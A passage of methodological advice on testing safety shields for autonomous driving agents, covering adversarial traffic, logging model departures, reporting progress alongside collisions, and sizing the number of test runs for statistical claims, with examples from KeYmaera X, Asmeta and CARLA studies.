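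The other drivers in the tests should use the full range of behaviour that the shield's model allows. If the model allows the car in front to brake at 8 m/s², some test runs must include such braking. In the KeYmaera X study, the same network went from no crashes to 996 when the other drivers' behaviour changed. Recorded traffic contains few emergencies, so an engineer would need to add some. An agent that seeks collisions, like the adversarial one in the ABZ challenge, is also useful because it forces the shield to intervene constantly.

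The test software should log every departure from the model, such as a speed out of range or a movement the model rules out. It should also count the steps in which the shield was switched off or relied on a fallback. If a model monitor disables the shield for most of a drive, a clean result is evidence about the agent alone. Rerunning any crash with smaller simulation steps shows whether it was an artifact of the step size.

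Tests of shielded agents should report progress as well as collisions. With the "super safe" version of the Asmeta shield, the base agent had a perfect safety record and covered 80 metres. The shielded agents in Aachen caused no collisions but rarely reached their destinations. Both measures should be compared with results from the same test without a shield.

Finally, a test must include enough runs to support its claim, and its report must state how many. The report on the CARLA tests of delayed shields omits this number, and the parking-lot study of probabilistic shields gives no collision counts. With no crashes in 50 runs, the true crash rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence, and with none in 1,000 runs it could be 0.3%. These limits hold only for situations like those in the test. In the KeYmaera X study, the second network completed 1,000 runs without a crash, but a targeted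 search then found thousands of starting points from which it crashed.
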